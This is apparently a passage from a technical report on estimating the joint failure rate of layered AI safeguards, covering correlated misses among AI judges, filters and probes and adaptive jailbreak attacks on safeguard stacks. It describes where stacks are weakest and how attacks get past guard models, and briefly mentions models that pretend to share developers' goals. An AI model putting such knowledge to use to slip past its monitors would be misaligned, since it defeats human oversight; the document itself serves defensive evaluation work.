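The weighted sum over routes uses the deployed product's rate of 0.045 as an input. Composing probabilities instead calculates that rate by multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails. Whether the result is correct depends on which requests each safeguard was tested on.

### The chain rule

In the worked example, the unguarded model fulfilled 180 of the 200 requests, the trained model 36 and the full product 9. Suppose, as seems likely, that the 9 are among the 36 and the 36 are among the 180. Suppose also that monitoring and account controls stopped none of these single requests, so that the filters account for the whole drop from 36 to 9. Then the deployed rate is

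180/200 × 36/180 × 9/36 = 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.045.

This is the chain rule of probability. Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance that a safeguard misses a request that has got past everything before it. Refusal training misses 20% of the requests that the model is able to fulfill, and the filters miss 25% of the requests that get past refusal training. The calculation doesn't assume that the safeguards fail independently, because the 25% is the filters' miss rate on the same requests they have to catch in the deployed product.

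The 9 comes from the test of the whole product, so a developer who can fill in the last factor already knows the chance that all the safeguards fail. The chain rule still shows how much each safeguard contributes. In the example, refusal training stops 144 requests and the filters stop another 27.

An easy mistake is to multiply the three variants' success rates, which gives 0.90 × 0.18 × 0.045 = 0.0073, about a sixth of the true rate. The 0.18 already includes the model's 0.90, and the 0.045 already includes both, so the product counts the same protection two or three times.

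### Safeguards tested apart

Often nobody has tested the whole product, or one team tests the model and another tests the filters. In the example, the filters alone let through 27 of the 180 requests that the unguarded model could fulfill, a miss rate of 0.15. The product rule multiplies this by the other separate results:

0.90 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.027.

That would be 5.4 requests in 200, but the product let through 9. The estimate is too low because it uses 0.15 where the chain rule uses 0.25. A full breakdown of the 180 requests explains the difference.

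| | Filters miss | Filters catch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training misses | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| Refusal training catches | 18 | 126 | 144 |
| Total | 27 | 153 | 180 |

The filters miss 12.5% of the requests that refusal training catches and 25% of those it misses. They are weakest where the product needs them most, and a test of the filters on all 180 requests averages this away. (The breakdown assumes that the filters treat a request the same way whichever model sits behind them. A real output filter might not, since the trained model words its answers differently.)

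In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) apply the product rule to AI safeguards, using assumed detection rates. If the model refuses 60% of direct attempts to override its instructions, an input filter catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% of attempts get through. They run the calculation separately for each kind of attack, which is a good idea because some safeguards cannot detect some attacks at all. When the hostile instructions are in a document that the model retrieves, adding the input filter lowers the assumed success rate only from 80% to 76%. The model and both filters never stop requests for documents that the user has no right to see, so only access control blocks them.

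Darapaneni and colleagues also list three ways independence fails. Safeguards built from the same family of models can be fooled by the same input. Two filters can both fail to read the same language. In a design that isolates one model from untrusted text, an attack that crosses the boundary can leave only one layer of protection. They still consider the product rule the right starting point, since it at least identifies attacks that only one safeguard can stop.

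### What separate results can establish

Suppose the developer knows that refusal training misses 36 of the 180 requests and the filters miss 27, but not how many they both miss. The overlap cannot be larger than 27, because every joint failure is also a miss by the filters. It could be zero, because 36 and 27 together come to far less than 180. In general,

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(p₁, p₂),

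where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. So the product might let through anything from 0 to 27 of the 200 requests, a rate between 0 and 0.135. If the developer can tolerate 0.06, the separate tests do not settle whether the product passes. The product rule's 0.027 is inside the range, but nothing in the separate results makes it more credible than 0.10.

A cautious developer can use the upper limit, which assumes only that the safeguards don't interfere with each other and nothing about how their failures overlap. With more than two safeguards, the upper limit is still the lowest single miss rate, so adding weaker layers doesn't lower it. Both limits apply only to the tested requests as they were worded, and an attacker who rewrites those requests to get past the combined safeguards can succeed more often than the upper limit.

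### Measuring the overlap

A developer who has run the same requests past both safeguards can replace the range with an exact figure. The usual statistic is φ (phi), the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no results. It is 0 when the misses are independent and positive when they overlap more than chance would produce. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for two safeguards that receive the same input:

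P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For the 180 requests, p₁ = 0.20, p₂ = 0.15 and φ = 0.14. The formula gives a joint failure rate of 0.03 + 0.14 × 0.143 = 0.05, which matches the 9 joint failures in 180 requests. When φ = 0, the formula reduces to the product rule.

The calculation uses only the 180 requests, out of 200, that the unguarded model could fulfill. Counting the other 20 would credit both safeguards with stopping requests that the model could not have fulfilled anyway, and this shared credit would raise φ to 0.16.

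Even a φ of 0.14 raises the joint failure rate by two-thirds here, and the proportional increase is far larger when failures are rare. With two safeguards that each miss 1% of requests, the joint rate is 1 in 10,000 if they fail independently and about 15 in 10,000 if φ = 0.14. The product rule is therefore a fair approximation for stronger safeguards only when φ is much smaller.

φ is also awkward to compare between pairs, because it can only reach 1 if both safeguards have the same miss rate. Yang reports each φ beside the highest value its pair could have. In the example that maximum is 0.84, which would require all 27 of the filters' misses to be among the 36.

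A test of this size can barely detect the overlap. If the safeguards failed independently at these rates, 9 or more joint misses would turn up in about 6% of such tests. A developer who used the common 5% threshold would therefore report no significant correlation, and might then multiply the safeguards' failure rates and get an estimate 40% below the observed joint miss rate.

For three or more safeguards, knowing φ for every pair is not enough to determine how often they all fail together. Suppose three safeguards each miss half of all requests and no pair is correlated. The product rule gives a joint miss rate of one-eighth, but the true rate could be anywhere from zero to one-quarter. For related reasons, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how components fail together.

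### Counting equivalent layers

Yang proposes a measure that works for a stack of any size. It expresses the observed joint miss rate as the number of independent layers that would produce it:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates).

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. In the example, it is √(0.20 × 0.15) = 0.173, so the result is ln(0.05) / ln(0.173) = 1.71. The developer's two safeguards together let through as much as 1.71 independent safeguards that each miss 17.3%.

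Full independence would give 2 layers. Complete overlap would give slightly more than 1, because even then the better safeguard catches more than an average one. Yang calls this value the floor and calculates it by replacing the joint miss rate with the lowest separate one. Here the floor is 1.08, so the stack is about two-thirds of the way from complete overlap to independence. The estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for 9 joint misses in 180 corresponds to about 1.4 to 2.1 layers.

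The count measures how much the safeguards' misses overlap, not how much protection they give. Two safeguards that each miss 80% of requests, independently of each other, count as 2 layers and let through 64%. Two that both miss the same 5% count as 1 layer and let through 5%. The second pair protects better despite its lower count, so the count is only useful alongside the joint miss rate.

### Where the method comes from

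Chemical engineers have multiplied failure probabilities this way since the 1990s, in a technique called layers of protection analysis. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed. Suppose a reactor's cooling fails once in ten years, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve sticks one time in a hundred. The reactor then bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

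Under this technique, a layer counts only if it is independent of the other layers and someone can check that it works. An alarm and an automatic shutdown that read the same sensor would not count as two layers, because one broken sensor disables both. An AI developer would have to ask whether the filter and the product were built from the same base model or trained on the same examples, and whether one stolen staff account could switch off several controls. I suspect that many safeguard stacks have fewer layers that meet both conditions than their diagrams show.

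Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and aircraft, can handle dependence between safeguards more directly. In an event tree, analysts trace an accident from its first event through each safeguard in turn. The probability at each branch can depend on what happened at earlier branches, as in the chain rule of probability. Analysts separately look for common causes of failure, such as a fire or a design error that disables several safeguards at once.

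The standard tool for common causes is the beta factor. In Yang's definition, it is the conditional probability that a common cause takes out the other channels too. In the simplest version, two safeguards have the same miss rate p, a share β of each one's misses comes from the common cause, and the remaining misses are independent:

P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If we give both safeguards in the example the average miss rate of 0.173, a joint miss rate of 0.05 implies a β of about 0.17. Roughly one in six of each safeguard's misses would then come from something that defeats both.

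In this model, if a common cause defeats every layer, adding more layers cannot bring the joint miss rate below βp, which is about 0.029 here. By comparison, five independent safeguards that each have a miss rate of 0.173 would jointly miss about 0.00016 of requests. A new layer can lower the joint rate below βp only if the common cause does not affect that layer.

### Why separately built components fail together

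Systems can fail from a common cause even when they share no parts. Software engineers learned this from N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The engineers hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make different mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee showed why that is not enough. They define a function θ(x), the proportion of all programmers who would get input x wrong. It amounts to a measure of how difficult each input is. Two teams picked at random fail independently on any particular input, but across all inputs

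P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise the product rule underestimates joint failure. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time in one setting and 60% in another. If someone picks the setting at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% the product rule gives. Seeing one coin land tails makes the second setting more likely, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too.

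The gap can be much larger. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example with five possible inputs, one of which arises 99% of the time and causes no trouble. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. Multiplying this by itself gives a probability of 0.0000336 that two programs fail together, but the true figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. When one program fails, the input is almost certainly a difficult one, so the other program also fails 64% of the time.

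Safeguards differ from each other more than two programs written to one specification do, so a later version of the theory fits them better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A × average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

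*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* says that everything depends on this covariance. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller show that this is possible in theory. This possibility is the best argument for combining safeguards that work in different ways.

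The worked example could easily be a case of shared difficulty. Suppose 60 of the 180 requests look like ordinary technical questions, the other 120 are openly harmful, and the two safeguards fail independently within each group.

| Group | Requests | Refusal training misses | Filters miss | Expected joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to recognize | 60 | 24 (40%) | 21 (35%) | 8.4 |
| Openly harmful | 120 | 12 (10%) | 6 (5%) | 0.6 |
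| All | 180 | 36 (20%) | 27 (15%) | 9.0 |

The total matches the measured 9, although the two safeguards' failures are uncorrelated within each group. So a positive φ may only mean that some requests are hard for both safeguards. It doesn't prove that they share a flaw, a vendor or training data. The product rule would work if the developer applied it to each group separately, but the developer would need to know what makes a request hard.

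The rate of 9 in 180 also depends on attackers sending hard and easy requests in the same proportions as the test. Someone who sends only hard requests succeeds 14% of the time, nearly three times the 5% average.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence appears in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. The programs read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers used a different set of tests for each program because a single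 set could have filtered out faults that the programs shared.

They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the output with that of a reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

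Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. By chance alone they would have shared about two failures, but they shared 325. Knight and Leveson found that about half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Several students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of angles was the same as comparing the angles, but rounding can change the result in borderline cases. The researchers didn't think the specification caused the shared faults. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, as a theory of shared difficulty would predict.

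Knight and Leveson had tested one small problem, mostly with programmers who had little professional experience, and they were careful not to conclude that N-version programming fails. Some of its supporters attacked the work anyway. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses these critics of misdescribing the work.

Redundancy helped even though failures were correlated. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs drawn from the same 27, deciding by majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were still less reliable than some single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee that a particular system will improve.

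Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used 23 models in five coding tools to write the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that encloses them. Changing the language or the tool often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had some failures, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

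Voting also reduced failures here, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Ron and colleagues conclude that the technique is useful even though the assumption behind it is false.

The programs in these experiments vote, whereas any one layer in a safeguard stack can block a request. An extra layer therefore cannot be outvoted, and it does not add misses unless it interferes with the others. The experiments also used random inputs, which are a gentler test than an attacker. Their finding that separate development is poor evidence of independent failure still applies to safeguards, even when the people or models developing them never communicate.

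Testing cannot easily supply better evidence either when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. If two safeguards each miss 1 request in 1,000, multiplying gives a joint rate of one in a million, and confirming that directly would take about three million requests without a joint failure. If the failures were correlated with φ = 0.14, the true rate would be about 1 in 7,100. Developers are most tempted to multiply when the direct test is too large to run, and then they usually cannot check the independence assumption either.

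### False alarms add up

Harmful requests get through only if every safeguard misses, but a harmless request fails if any one safeguard blocks it. If the false alarms are independent and the safeguards wrongly block shares f₁ and f₂ of harmless requests, the stack blocks

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂).

If safeguards err independently, two that each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests together block almost 4%, and ten block 18%. However much their errors overlap, the combined rate for two safeguards is between the larger of their individual rates and the sum of both. Overlap helps here, because two safeguards that block the same harmless requests annoy fewer users than two that block different ones.

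This formula can also fail. Based on Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate tests, their stack should have refused 60% of harmless requests, but the assembled stack refused 83%. A developer who adds a layer therefore has to rerun the harmless requests as well as the harmful ones.

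## How often AI safeguards fail together: the measurements

Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI safeguards fail independently, as the product rule assumes. Yang tested several safeguards on the same fixed set of agent actions, with no adaptive attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated attacker to search for prompts that would get past each of a chat model's safeguards, and then past the full stack.

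### Rules and AI judges

Yang collected 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose. A safeguard should block 560 of them and allow 379. The other 180 deserve only a warning, and Yang left them out of the error counts. One layer is a set of 174 fixed rules that check the proposed action for text patterns. The other four are general-purpose chat models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Opus 4.8 answered some of the Opus batches.

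The table compares observed joint misses with the number expected if the two layers failed independently. It uses the lenient count, which treats sending an action to a human as a catch.

| Pair | Missed by each alone, of 560 | Expected joint misses | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 6.2 | 29 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 10.0 | 43 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 10.0 | 49 |
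| Rules and Haiku | 75 and 59 | 7.9 | 9 |
| Rules and Opus | 75 and 59 | 7.9 | 7 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 75 and 95 | 12.7 | 10 |

Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5% of the actions, so the product rule predicts that 1.1% get past both. The measured share is 5.2%, nearly five times as high. The rules miss 13.4%, so the product rule predicts that 1.4% get past both the rules and Opus. The measured share is 1.3%.

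The three judges in the table come from one company, but using a judge from another company helped little. GPT-5.5 missed only 8 actions by this count, and Haiku also missed 6 of them. Yang later tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three sets of actions, and its misses overlapped with those of the other four judges about as strongly as theirs overlapped with each other's.

On the strict count, which treats referral to a human as a miss, the median φ was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.01 for the rules paired with a judge. Any two judges provided 1.2 to 1.4 equivalent layers, while the rules plus one judge provided 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together provided 1.65, less than the rules with any single judge. When Yang repeated the test with other model versions, the individual miss rates changed a lot, but the gap between judge pairs and rules-judge pairs remained.

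The data are too thin to rule out a moderate correlation between the failures of rules and judges, so Yang does not conclude that they fail independently. An odds ratio can express the overlap. It divides a judge's odds of missing an action that the rules missed by its odds of missing one that they caught, so independence gives a ratio of 1. For the rules and Haiku, the 90% interval runs from 0.56 to 2.32, so a miss by the rules might more than double the odds of a miss by Haiku. For the rules and GPT-5.5, which made very few errors, the interval runs from 0.31 to 10.

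Yang had also planned a looser test, in which a pair would count as nearly independent if its φ was reliably below 0.30. All four rule pairs passed, but GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed even though their odds ratio was 8.5, so Yang dropped the test.

Results were less favorable on another team's data, where every layer missed more than half of 558 risky code snippets. The misses of the rules and one judge were only about midway between independent and completely overlapping, but the misses of pairs of judges overlapped more.

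### What an extra layer adds

A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard usually knows how well it performs alone. Yang tested whether that performance predicts how much the safeguard adds to a stack. For each possible stack of three of the four judges, Yang took the actions the stack missed and counted how many the rules would catch and how many the remaining judge would catch. Summed over the four stacks, on the strict count, the rules caught 86 and the remaining judge caught 22.

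Yang then extended the rules with a pack written for cloud systems. This cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the total number of catches they added to the judges' stayed at 86. The pack's new catches came almost entirely from one set of actions, and all four judges had already caught every action in that set. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the actions on its own but caught 9 that the judges had missed.

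So a layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to its value in the stack, but the overlap between its misses and its partner's is not enough to judge it by either. The original rules missed 46 of the 87 actions in the set about cloud systems and infrastructure, which they did not target. Even if such a layer's misses were independent of its partner's, it would let through about half of the actions its partner missed.

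### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed protected Vicuna and Llama 2, two small open models from 2023, with seven safeguards:

- a filter for text that the model itself finds improbable
- a check for unusual tokens, the short pieces into which a model splits text
- a guard model, which is a separate AI classifier that checks prompts and answers
- two probes, which read the protected model's internal activity at different depths
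- a standing instruction that encourages refusal
- a wrapper that sends several slightly altered copies of each prompt and follows the majority of the responses

They attacked each one with the same 100 harmful requests and repeated every attack three times. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded for 74% of requests with no safeguard. The guard model cut this to 3%, and the wrapper cut it to 65%. With any of the other five, the success rate stayed between 72% and 75%.

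Attacks on different safeguards tend to succeed for the same requests, with φ between 0.488 and 0.646 across the fifteen pairs of safeguards that leave out the guard model. This is not by itself strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because some requests are easier than others to get answered, and an attack would tend to succeed on those whatever safeguard it faced.

To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguard and compared which requests succeeded. The average φ between runs was 0.620, with the three estimates ranging from 0.564 to 0.658. Five of the fifteen pairs of safeguards exceeded this average, none by more than 0.026. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that any particular pairing adds to the correlation, but the safeguards still don't fail independently, since a φ near 0.6 is far from 0.

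Pairs that included the guard model had a φ between 0.014 and 0.110. The guard model failed too rarely under this attack for these low values to be strong evidence of near-independence.

Yang says the overlap between AI judges matches the φ of 0.30 to 0.75 in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Yang's judges all saw the same actions, whereas those φ values came from attacks that used a different prompt for each safeguard.

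Alotaibi and Ahmed also sent the same 800 prompts through every safeguard. The improbable-text filter and one of the probes had a φ of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on Vicuna's own answers. They had no shared weakness that would explain the result. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 of the 800 prompts. An evaluator who had not run the prompts on Vicuna without safeguards might have mistaken inactive safeguards for perfectly correlated ones.

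### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the safeguards together. Their prediction for each stack was the share of requests for which every separate attack had succeeded.

| Model and stack | Best single safeguard | Predicted from separate attacks | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Vicuna, six without the guard model | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
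| Llama 2, all seven | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0 of 300 attempts |
| Llama 2, six without the guard model | 0.053 | 0.013 | 0.063 |

With the guard model included, too few attacks succeeded to compare the columns. Without it, the assembled stack let through more attacks than predicted on both models. On Vicuna, the six safeguards together outperformed the best single safeguard by 7 points, rather than the 17 predicted from the separate attacks. On Llama 2, the stack was no better than its best member. The same was true of all four two-safeguard stacks that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested on Vicuna.

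They attribute the gap between prediction and result to safeguards interacting once assembled. Chance could account for much of it. An attack that relies on random search will fail on some requests that it would beat on another try, and the prediction counts only requests for which every separate attack got lucky. With no safeguard at all, each run on Vicuna succeeds for 74% of requests, and with a φ of 0.62 two runs would both succeed for

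0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67.

So the same method would predict 67% for a stack of two safeguards that do nothing, 7 points below the attacker's actual success rate of 74%. The gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points. One of those pairs was two filters that had blocked at most 7 of the 800 shared prompts, so they had little opportunity to interact. Requiring six separate attacks to succeed lowers the prediction further. Whatever the cause, a developer who estimates a stack's failure rate this way will underestimate it.

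The evidence for interaction is much better on harmless requests, because no random search is involved. On Vicuna, the stack was predicted to refuse 60% of these requests but refused 83%, and the gap was identical in all three repeats. Of the 100 requests, the stack refused every one that any member had refused alone, plus 23 that no member had. The standing instruction and the wrapper both change what the model reads, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes separately. On a second set of harmless requests, the stack refused 398 of 400.

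Almost all the protection came from the guard model, and how much it protected depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second attack method with about a thirtieth of the search effort. It did much worse than the first against the six other safeguards, but it got past the guard model for 19% of requests, compared with 3% for the first. They note that 81% of the second method's attempts failed against the guard model, but 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard model stopped very little that Vicuna would have answered.

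The performance of other safeguards depended just as much on the type of attack. The improbable-text filter blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. The better of the two probes blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but none of the 300 prompts that the main attack produced on Vicuna. A miss rate measured against one attack, and any correlation calculated from it, may not hold for another attack.

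### Errors shared between AI models

Many safeguards are language models, so the overlap among Yang's judges could reflect a general tendency of language models to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for this tendency in more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

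Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. They also found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after accounting for accuracy. If the same applies to safety, an output filter built on a model closely related to the product's own may let through too many of its unsafe answers.

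In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation (φ) between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula for correlated votes gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so the panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. The three most correlated pairs were all models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.603. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

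One layer is enough to block in a safeguard stack, so how often all nine judges were wrong together is more useful than how they voted. All nine were wrong 51 times in 1,000, while independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong about once in 25,000. By Yang's measure, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.6 independent layers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much the two units can differ. A majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly. The best single model did better, at 90.5%, because models that failed usually chose the same wrong option. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions. In a safeguard stack, that one model could block a harmful request, but any of the others could also block a harmless one.

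Models also share errors when they have no list of answers to choose from. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Some differences between models reduce the overlap in their errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models generate text by measuring how much space a compression program saves when it compresses two models' answers together. Pairs with less in common by this measure shared fewer errors on ten unrelated groups of tests. Excess agreement on wrong answers fell by about half, from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. The link between difference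 and shared errors was modest after they allowed for ability and similarity of meaning, with a rank correlation of −0.216.

### Shared difficulty or a shared flaw

Safeguards may fail together because some requests are hard for all of them, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, or because they share a flaw. Replacing one safeguard could remove a shared flaw, but a request that is hard for all safeguards would probably get past the replacement too.

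Three of the studies estimate how much of the problem comes from difficulty. Kohli estimates this for the accuracy that the panel loses compared with independent judges, and the other two estimate it for the overlap between failures.

| Study and setting | How it measured difficulty | Share due to difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, Vicuna | Success rate with no safeguard | 71% |
| Same data, fitted statistical model | Estimated from all the attacks | 83% |
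| Vicuna, second attack method | Success rate with no safeguard | 48% |
| Llama 2 | Success rate with no safeguard | 34% |
| Yang, pairs of judges | Misses by the other two judges | 54% to 62% |
| Same pairs | Misses by the other two judges and the rules | 32% to 48% |
| Kohli, main data set | Disagreement among 100 human labelers | 7% to 14% |

The estimates disagree largely because the studies define difficulty differently. Yang calls an action difficult if other layers miss it. A flaw shared by all the judges would make them miss the same actions, and this method would count the flaw as difficulty. Adding the rules to the measure lowers the share attributed to difficulty, because the actions that rules miss are a poor guide to what judges find hard. Kohli's measure has the opposite problem, because a sentence pair can be clear to people but hard for every language model, and the measure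 would leave that out of the difficulty share. Yang concludes that the available data cannot settle the question, and Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude the same about their own data.

Yang tested one possible shared flaw directly, by checking whether two judges were more likely to miss the same action if its text disguised a command. They were less likely to, though the narrower version of the test had at most three joint misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed's best candidate for a shared flaw was their pair of probes, which read the same network and were trained on the same examples. Of the fifteen pairs, the probes had the highest φ both before the correction for difficulty (0.646) and after it (0.268). But the corrected values, which went as low as 0.002, had wide margins of error, so the probes' lead could be chance.

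The best clue is the contrast between Yang's rules and judges. All five layers saw the same 560 actions, but the rules mostly did not tend to miss what the judges missed, as they should have if some actions were hard for any safeguard. Actions that are hard for one chat model seem to be hard for other chat models in particular, which fits Littlewood and Miller's version of the theory, where each method has its own difficulty function. But "hard for chat models" could equally describe a flaw that chat models share, so this result does not clearly separate difficulty from shared flaws. On the other team's code snippets, the rules and judges tended to miss the same cases, and difficulty accounted for 76% to 91% of the excess on the lenient count, so some cases seem to be hard for both kinds of safeguard.

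Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a case for shared flaws in the training methods meant to keep AI systems safe. They checked seven methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker model's labels all turned out to be vulnerable to the same five:

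- AI abilities that grow very fast or very far
- models that pretend to share their developers' goals
- narrow further training that makes a model behave badly across the board
- tasks where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it
- safety training that carries over to new situations in dangerous ways

Methods that act on a model's internal representations had a different set of weaknesses, and so did debate between two AI systems in front of a human judge. Dung and Mai suggest combining these two approaches.

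Their analysis, which they call exploratory, is conceptual and gives no failure rates. It also focuses more on AI systems that might cause harm on their own than on people misusing them. Still, refusal training commonly relies on human or AI feedback, so a developer that uses both refusal training and feedback training should hesitate to count them as two layers.

### What carries over to frontier products

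Neither stack study tests conditions that closely resemble those of a frontier product. Yang's judges are recent models, but the actions were fixed in advance, so the low correlation between rules and judges is an average over those actions. An attacker would look for the actions that both miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed used an adaptive attacker, but against small models more than three years old and safeguards that mostly did nothing. Both studies leave out account bans and long conversations.

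Their method also works less well as safeguards improve. On Llama 2, where the unprotected model complied with only 15% of requests, the three estimates of the control were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, too scattered for any comparison. A frontier stack that fails once in a thousand attempts would produce even fewer failures to correlate, so developers are unlikely to get a precise φ for their strongest safeguards.

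Published miss rates for single safeguards don't transfer well either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models. One, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 85.3% of the full test set but only 33.8% of the prompts that did not come from public data sets.

The overlap in AI models' errors is the finding most likely to carry over. It appears across vendors and across very different tasks, and Yang found it in models released in 2026. If errors keep converging as models improve, filters built on stronger models may overlap more. For two stacked filters that each miss 1% of requests, the φ of 0.43 that Yang found for a typical pair of judges would raise the joint miss rate from 1 in 10,000, the rate if misses were independent, to about 1 in 230. Correlations can change as miss rates fall, so this example only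 illustrates the possible scale.

Some frontier filters have two stages that form only one layer by design. In GPT-6 Astra's filter, the slower model reads only what the fast classifier flags, so a harmful answer gets through if either model misses it. The pair's miss rate is therefore at least as high as the weaker model's, and multiplying the two miss rates would be wrong even if the errors were independent. Overlapping misses help here, because two models that miss the same answers let fewer through than two that miss different ones.

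A developer also can't use φ from a published study in place of a test. In the worked example, refusal training misses 20% of the 180 requests that the model can fulfill, and the filters miss 15%. With Yang's typical φ for a rule layer and a judge, 0.01, the estimated deployed rate would be 0.029. With the 0.43 for two judges, it would be 0.082. The test of the whole product gave 0.045. A developer who can tolerate a rate of 0.06 would therefore pass the product using the first φ but fail it using the second.

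## Taking the worst case: attackers who choose and adapt

Multiplying failure rates requires guessing how safeguards overlap, and averaging requires guessing which routes attackers take. A developer can avoid both guesses by taking the worst case, which assumes that the attacker finds the weakest point. The result then depends heavily on whether the developer includes all three variants or only the weak points a real attacker could reach.

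### Two maxima

In the worked example, the maximum over the three variants is the unguarded model's 0.90, however well the safeguards work. A developer who based release decisions on that maximum would have no reason to build any safeguards.

This maximum is the right one when attackers have the unguarded model or can make it from stolen or published weights. *Security Stress Test*, a report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, found that an older jailbreak still worked on that model without modification. Because DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, it cannot fix known weaknesses in copies people have already downloaded.

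The other maximum covers only what a stated threat actor can do to the deployed system. The developer looks for the highest success rate across the attack methods, kinds of harm and access routes open to that actor. Safeguards get credit here, but only for how well they stop the most successful attack. The guard model that let through 3% of one attack and 19% of another would be scored at 19%.

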